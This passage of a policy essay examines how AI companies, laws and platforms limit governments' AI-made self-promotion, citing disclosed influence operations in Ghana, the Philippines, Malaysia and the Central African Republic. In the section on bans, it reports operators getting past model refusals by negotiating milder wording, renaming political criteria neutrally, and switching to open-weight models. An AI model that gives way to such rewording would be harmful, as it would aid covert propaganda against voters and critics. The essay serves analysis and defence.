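The obvious objection to covering such propaganda is that companies would be judging the speech of elected governments. Voters in Brazil and India choose their governments and can remove them, but they have no such control over the staff of a Californian company who would decide whether a poster was dignified or excessive. Developers already choose which uses to forbid, as Stanford CRFM points out, and only two of the ten in its 2023 survey gave users any justification when they enforced their policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a longer study of the same subject, describes the policies as a way for developers to regulate what people do with their models. Regulating how a government presents itself would be a large extension of that role.

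Such a rule would also be hard to apply well, because "glorification" has no agreed definition. A vaccination poster with the president's face on it mostly informs people but also glorifies him a little, and moderators would face thousands of such cases in languages they read badly. Blunt versions of the rule have been silly in practice. In March 2024, ahead of the American election, Midjourney temporarily blocked pictures of the two main candidates. Reporters who asked for Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach got a warning and then an "abuse alert", according to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election*. The company's chief executive, David Holz, admitted that "this moderation stuff is kind of hard". GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics* concluded that the company didn't want to decide which political speech was acceptable.

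HeyGen refuses all political content, so it doesn't have to decide which political uses are acceptable. But as written, its rule would have barred the Venezuelan journalists who used AI newsreaders to avoid arrest as well as the state broadcaster, which has studios it could use instead.

Governments can also punish a company that limits them. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026 after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company would have to care a great deal about government self-promotion to take the same risk over it, so the most likely result is a rule that it enforces against small countries but not against the US government.

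Cutting off a ministry's account might also have little benefit. The experiments so far suggest that flattering videos move opinion by a few points at most, and the ministry can switch to an open-weight model in an afternoon. Still, a company may reasonably refuse to help with something the customer can get elsewhere.

### Narrower changes

Much of the objection no longer applies if the rule depends on who is speaking and how many messages they send, not on what the messages say. OpenAI already restricts bulk messages for any party, including ruling ones, without deciding whether they are true or tasteful. Adding "the holder of a public office" to its list of candidates, parties and ballot measures would subject presidents to the rule that already covers their opponents. The rule would need an exemption for public information, which could use the earlier test of removing the leader from the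 message and seeing what information is left. Moderators would still face hard cases, though probably fewer than under a ban on "glorification".

OpenAI would be equally consistent if it instead dropped its campaign ban, as Anthropic did with its own broad rule, and relied on its clauses against deception. Challengers would gain the most, at least on paper, because they would regain tools that incumbents can already use through a ministry. Voters would get more political spam. Which change is better depends on how harmful one thinks honest bulk persuasion is. The evidence on that is thin for pictures and slogans but rather stronger for chatbots that argue.

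AI companies could ask state customers to name the sponsor of their content as well as label it as AI-made. This rule wouldn't require anyone to judge what the message said. Anthropic bans hiding a sponsor but doesn't require a visible credit.

ElevenLabs' approval system could achieve the most with the least judgement about speech if the company published its approvals. A public list of approved governments and the uses they agreed to would let people who hear their president speaking their language check whether his office had bought the voice from ElevenLabs. It would also let journalists ask why one government got permission to clone its leader's voice and another didn't.

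## What limits do companies, laws and platforms enforce in practice?

AI companies close the accounts of people who make propaganda for governments. But the cases they publish are nearly all covert influence operations, and most of those target foreign audiences. Six OpenAI publications from February 2025 to August 2026 and one from Anthropic in September 2026 together describe 27 influence operations. Five mainly helped the incumbents in the country they targeted. Two, from Iran and China, targeted audiences both at home and abroad. Two served opposition groups, and the other 18 targeted foreign audiences or worked for private clients.

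OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the most recent foreign case, in which accounts promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In another, described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), Chinese users asked ChatGPT for cartoons about American tariffs that showed only Donald Trump and left out Xi Jinping, which fits Xi's absence from cartoons at home. Operations can be hard to classify as foreign or domestic. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one that mostly attacked Vietnam and the Philippine president but also posted Cantonese comments in favour of Hong Kong's national security laws.

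Reports from Google and Meta contain little about governments promoting themselves to their own public. Google's January 2025 report on the misuse of its Gemini models dealt mainly with groups from Iran, China and Russia that were trying to influence other countries. Meta's threat report for the first quarter of 2025 covered networks from Iran, China and Romania. Only the Romanian network targeted people in its own country, and Meta didn't tie it to the government.

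### The seven operations aimed at a home public

OpenAI and Anthropic rate most operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content stuck in one community on one platform) to 6.

| Country | Whom it helped | Whom the company linked it to | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | The vice-president, running for president | DigitSol, a firm with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana | 2 |
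| Philippines | President Ferdinand Marcos | Comm&Sense, a local marketing firm | 2 |
| Malaysia | The prime minister | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology firm | 2 |
| Kenya | The energy minister and the ruling coalition | An unidentified person who also did retail marketing | 1 |
| Central African Republic | The president, and Russia | A Russian-speaking operator tied to the Wagner group's influence branch | 4 |
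| Iran | The state and its doctrine | Three state propaganda bodies | 3 |
| China | The Communist Party, mainly by harassing its critics | A person associated with law enforcement | Not rated |

OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes a campaign in Ghana whose operators ran a website for a supposed youth initiative called "Empowering Ghana". They had ChatGPT write 30 short comments at a time praising Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia's policies, and posted all 30 from a single account. The initiative's Instagram page had about 900,000 followers, but somebody had probably bought them, since 54% also followed the same account about Australian legislation. OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts before the December 2024 election, but the website and its social media pages kept publishing until the day after the vote, which Bawumia lost.

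The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes how the Philippine firm did much the same for Marcos. It set up five TikTok channels, posted the same videos on all of them and had dozens of empty accounts leave comments of up to ten words. On Facebook, it tried to flood the comments under news reports. Several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments on one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN came from the firm. None of the comments OpenAI found got ten or more replies, likes or shares. The firm also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches describing the operation's work.

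Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more ambitious Malaysian platform, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X, an invented news site, and voter profiles for all 222 parliamentary constituencies, sorted by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Users could choose how many artificial views a politician received, and someone requested a million for the prime minister. The company behind the platform also sought, apparently without success, a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, which ought to be investigating it.

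In the first three cases in the table, the AI company named a contractor but not the contractor's client. The evidence supports calling these operations proxies, but it doesn't establish that Bawumia, Marcos or the Malaysian prime minister ordered them. In practice, the only penalty falls on the contractor, which loses an account.

The count also doesn't measure how often governments use these products to promote themselves. None of the 27 cases involves a press office that openly published a heroic portrait of its leader. Investigators at these companies look for hidden sponsors and fake people, and the written rules mostly allow open self-promotion.

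### What a ban achieves

Companies can close an account quickly and without a court, but this doesn't reliably keep operators out. OpenAI believes that the Philippine operators tried several times to come back. Anthropic learned of the Kenyan operator, who used Claude to write tweets, through a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. The Bangladeshi who ran an opposition fake-news operation rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

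Operators also work around refusals by the models themselves. Claude objected to parts of the Malaysian work, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. In the Central African Republic, an operator had Claude draft contracts that required a radio station's staff to be loyal to the president and to Russia, and had it score their articles so that he could decide whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, he gave the criteria neutral names and kept them. He also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

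Anthropic tests this with simulated conversations that copy an influence operation step by step. In its 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time. That is good, but an operator can try again. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 46% of the time. (Real attempts aren't independent, because repeated ones help the company notice the account.)

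Bans are most effective against operations that have nothing except generated text. The radio operation earned the highest rating in the table because it owned a way to reach people. It broadcast every day on 98.9 FM and traded airtime for places on a Russian training scheme for journalists, and closing one Claude account doesn't take it off the air. Followers also provide reach, and a president's account already has them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian network that generated seven tweets from one prompt and posted them from different accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827.

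### Synthesia's avatars

In early 2023, avatars from the company Synthesia appeared in Venezuelan state propaganda as invented newsreaders. Synthesia reported their channel, "House of News", to YouTube, which removed it. The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023) quotes a Synthesia spokeswoman as saying that "if you're pretending to be a journalist", the account will be banned. The Irish Times (2023) reports that YouTube suspended five accounts that had shared misinformation favourable to the government.

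But Venezuelan state television had broadcast one of the videos, about the supposed earnings of a baseball competition. Neither Synthesia nor YouTube can take a state broadcaster off the air.

Weeks earlier, Synthesia's avatars had appeared in videos that urged the people of Burkina Faso to support the "authorities of the transition", meaning Ibrahim Traoré's junta. One avatar introduced herself as Alisha, a pan-Africanist. Synthesia identified and banned the user, according to a copy of Vice's report in the AI Incident Database, but its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, declined to tell the reporters who it was.

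Somebody therefore knows who made at least one set of the pro-Traoré videos, though the investigators who later studied YouTube upload dates could not identify the makers. Companies have good reasons to protect customers' identities, but those reasons look weaker when a customer has broken the rules by impersonating a country's supporters. OpenAI and Anthropic now routinely name the firms they ban.

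### Three things companies can't easily get round

Open-weight models are the clearest limit on what companies can enforce, because a company cannot switch off a copy that someone else runs. The Chinese user in the table asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operation had gone ahead without its help. Other reports from the same user described the use of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that run on the operators' own computers, and claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations. American open-weight models can be used the same way. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes another Chinese user debugging a social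 media monitoring tool whose code called a small version of Meta's Llama.

Governments are also large customers of AI companies. The US Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory of its AI tools lists Google's Veo 3, a video generator, and Adobe Firefly for editing images, videos and other public affairs material. It estimates that the department holds between 100 and 1,000 licences. The inventory doesn't match tools to posts, so it doesn't establish which software, if any, the department used to depict alligators in immigration officers' caps. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, and Google asked for 47 cents per agency. Companies offering such discounts to win government customers are unlikely to start by policing how press offices use their products.

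State pressure works on companies that might comply anyway. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed other suppliers the consequences a company can face for refusing.

### The American ban on government propaganda

Since 1951, the US Congress has written into its annual spending laws that agencies may not use the money for "publicity or propaganda" at home unless Congress has authorised it. The laws don't define either word. Over the decades, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has interpreted the ban as covering three kinds of material.

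Self-aggrandisement is publicity meant to stress the importance of an agency, its officials or its work. Purely partisan material serves a party or candidate and has no real connection with the agency's official functions. Covert propaganda hides from its audience that the government is the source.

The third category has produced the clearest rulings. In 2004 GAO ruled against the health department over videos about a new Medicare law. The department had hired a woman to pose as a reporter, and local stations broadcast the videos as news without telling viewers who had made them. In 2005 GAO ruled against the Department of Education, which had paid the commentator Armstrong Williams to promote its school reforms without disclosing the payment. An agency that replaced the hired reporter with a Synthesia newsreader would break the same rule, because the rule prohibits hiding the source.

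For the same reason, the rule covers almost nothing on Trump's feed. The White House posted the picture of him as a king on its own X account, so the post was not covert. The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong was false, but its source was also openly identified.

The king picture doesn't fit the purely partisan category much better. It celebrated the administration's attempt to end New York's congestion charge, and one sentence about transport policy is enough for an agency to connect a post to its official functions. An image of Trump with a call to vote Republican would fit the category better.

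That leaves self-aggrandisement, which seems to describe a picture of the president in a crown exactly. But GAO gives agencies a lot of room to defend their policies, and they can nearly always name one. I suspect an image with no policy in it, such as the White House's Superman picture, is most likely to fail the test. The money spent on it would be trivial, perhaps an hour of somebody's salary. The test is even harder to apply to Trump's own account, since a fan's picture that he reposts himself may cost the taxpayer nothing.

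If GAO did find a violation, it would mean the agency had spent money that Congress hadn't given it for that purpose, and the agency would have to report this to the president and Congress. Wilful violations carry criminal penalties, but prosecutors seem never to have used them. GAO can't fine anyone, and its opinions don't bind the executive. After the Medicare ruling, the Justice Department told agencies that GAO was wrong and that a video that only informs people isn't propaganda, even if it hides its source.

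### The Hatch Act

The Hatch Act of 1939 bars federal employees from using their official authority to affect an election, and bars most of them from political activity while on duty or in a government building. Political activity means activity directed at the success or failure of a party, a candidate for partisan office or a partisan political group.

The Hatch Act exempts the president and vice-president, so Trump could post a picture of himself leading Republican candidates into battle on the morning of an election without breaking it. The staff who run the White House's X account are not exempt, but the Green Lantern video they posted before the midterms showed no candidate. An investigator would have to argue that everyone understood the video as an appeal for Trump's party, which might well be true but would be difficult to prove.

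Anyone can file a complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such cases. For ordinary employees, a board decides on the punishment, which can include dismissal. When the accused is a senior White House official, the office sends its findings to the president, who decides how to respond even if he is the person the official was praising.

### Disclosure in Europe and India

The European Union's AI Act requires only disclosure from anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, including public authorities. Its definition of a deepfake is broader than the usual one and covers AI-made images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A synthetic crowd in a recognisable square should therefore count even if the picture shows no real person. An unlabelled clone of a prime minister's voice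 should also count, even if the prime minister consented.

The Act treats satire more lightly. Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still disclose that it contains AI content, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A picture of a president as a medieval knight may not need any disclosure, because nobody would mistake it for authentic. The Act also requires disclosure of AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Most press offices could claim to meet both conditions.

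The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A separate duty requires makers of AI generators to mark their output so that software can detect it, and makers whose generators were already on sale got a few months longer to comply. Hungary voted in April, less than four months before the disclosure duty took effect, so it did not cover Fidesz's campaign. If it had, the realistic video in which Péter Magyar appeared to talk about pension cuts would have needed a label. The phone call might have complied, because Viktor Orbán captioned it as AI.

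National authorities enforce the duty, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, so a government that wanted to ignore the rule could exempt itself from the penalty. In a country like Orbán's Hungary, the enforcing agency would also have been part of the state whose propaganda it was checking. The duty does not apply to fans who make videos in their spare time.

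Indian rules in force since 20 February 2026 make platforms responsible for prominently labelling "synthetically generated information", roughly AI-made or altered audio and video that people are likely to take for a real person or event. Large platforms must also ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic and check the answers by technical means. Narendra Modi's cartoonish soft fakes mostly fall outside the rules' definition, but his party's dubbed speeches seem to meet it unless they count as routine translation, which the rules exempt if it doesn't mislead.

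The same amendment cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful material after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. This helps victims of deepfakes, but it also lets a ministry get a critic's video taken down within three hours, and critics cannot issue such orders.

In October 2025, India's Election Commission told parties to put a label covering at least a tenth of the visible area on AI campaign content, and to remove misleading items from their official accounts within three hours of learning about them. These instructions apply to ruling parties as well as others, but not to ministries outside election periods.

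### State resources in campaigns

International standards come closer to addressing the main problem, the advantage of holding office. In 1990 the states that now belong to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed in Copenhagen to keep a clear separation between the state and political parties. In 2016 the OSCE's election office, ODIHR, and the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published guidelines against the misuse of "administrative resources", which include staff, money, buildings and official communication channels. Under the guidelines, using a ministry's account to campaign for the ruling party is a misuse whether or not the images are AI-generated.

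The African Union's charter on democracy promises contestants fair access to state-controlled media, but no police force enforces it. Observers report breaches, usually after the vote. On AI-made propaganda, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights passed a resolution in March 2025 asking for guidelines on the integrity of online information, and for civil society groups and regulators to monitor the platforms. The Institute for Security Studies calls the resolution worthy but expects it to be hard to carry out.

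All these standards are also about elections. A ruler who cancels elections escapes them.

### Who could bring a case against an incumbent

A political rival has the best record of enforcing limits. The Hungarian party Tisza sued a news site over a 600-page economic programme that named the party, and persuaded a court that Tisza had nothing to do with it, though the correction came after the vote. But no rival has an obvious claim against a flattering picture of the president, because the picture doesn't refer to the rival.

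A person whom the government has portrayed falsely has a stronger complaint but, in the United States, a poor chance of winning. Levy Armstrong could argue that the doctored photograph defamed her, but the law that allows people to sue the federal government for wrongs by its employees excludes libel and slander. Suing the employees instead is unlikely to help, because the government usually takes their place as defendant if they were doing their jobs.

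Citizens can complain to the Office of Special Counsel or a European regulator, but American courts generally won't hear taxpayers' objections to government spending on publicity. Members of Congress can ask GAO for an opinion, and a majority can cut the budget. In practice, a president whose party controls Congress has little to fear from the publicity ban.

Neither elections nor courts limit the government in Burkina Faso. The junta has banned political parties, abolished the independent electoral commission and dissolved hundreds of civil society groups, according to the Institute for Security Studies. Even if investigators proved that the presidency had ordered the AI-generated songs praising Traoré, nobody in the country could safely take the evidence to a judge.

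The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US Senate bill that OpenAI supports, would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates in connection with an election. It could cover a realistic fake of Trump's opponents in Congress. It wouldn't cover his portraits of himself, and it probably wouldn't cover the false endorsement from Robert De Niro, who isn't a candidate.

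### Watermarks, labels and missing moderators

Even without a court, people can at least check where a picture came from. OpenAI now marks its images in two ways. It attaches a signed record, or metadata, to the file in a format called C2PA, which can describe how the image was made. It also embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, in the picture itself. The metadata holds more information but is easily lost, for example in a screenshot, which the watermark survives. OpenAI has also released a preview of a public tool that checks an image for both.

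Watermark checks have already caught governments using generative AI, as with Vladimir Putin's BRICS selfie and Trump's photograph of the White House column. The people who published these images either didn't know about the watermark or didn't care. A more careful press office would use an open-weight model with the watermarking removed, so finding no watermark doesn't prove that an image was made without AI. OpenAI's tool only recognises images from OpenAI's software, and a viewer has to suspect a picture before checking it.

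Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI also began turning requests for pictures of election interference into cartoons, so that nobody mistakes an imagined scene for a news photograph. This addresses deception, but it does less to limit persuasion if the Indian consultants are right that an obviously artificial picture still gets its message across.

Platforms are better placed than software companies to label what people see, because they handle every post, whatever tool made it. They can read the watermark and put a notice on the picture, and OpenAI has urged them to use such marks when they decide what to recommend. The notice would stay with the picture when it was shared within the platform, but would be lost when someone copied the file elsewhere, as happened to the "entirely fictional" notice on the invented Traoré speech.

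The platforms have meanwhile cut the staff who would handle difficult cases. The Institute for Security Studies reports that Meta, YouTube and X have all scaled back moderation in favour of asking users to flag false information. On X, a user's note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This protects against partisan pile-ons but works badly for pictures of a president, because people are so divided about him. It works even worse in a country where his opponents have learned not to rate things in public.

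On Truth Social, the decision to label Trump's pictures would fall to his own company.
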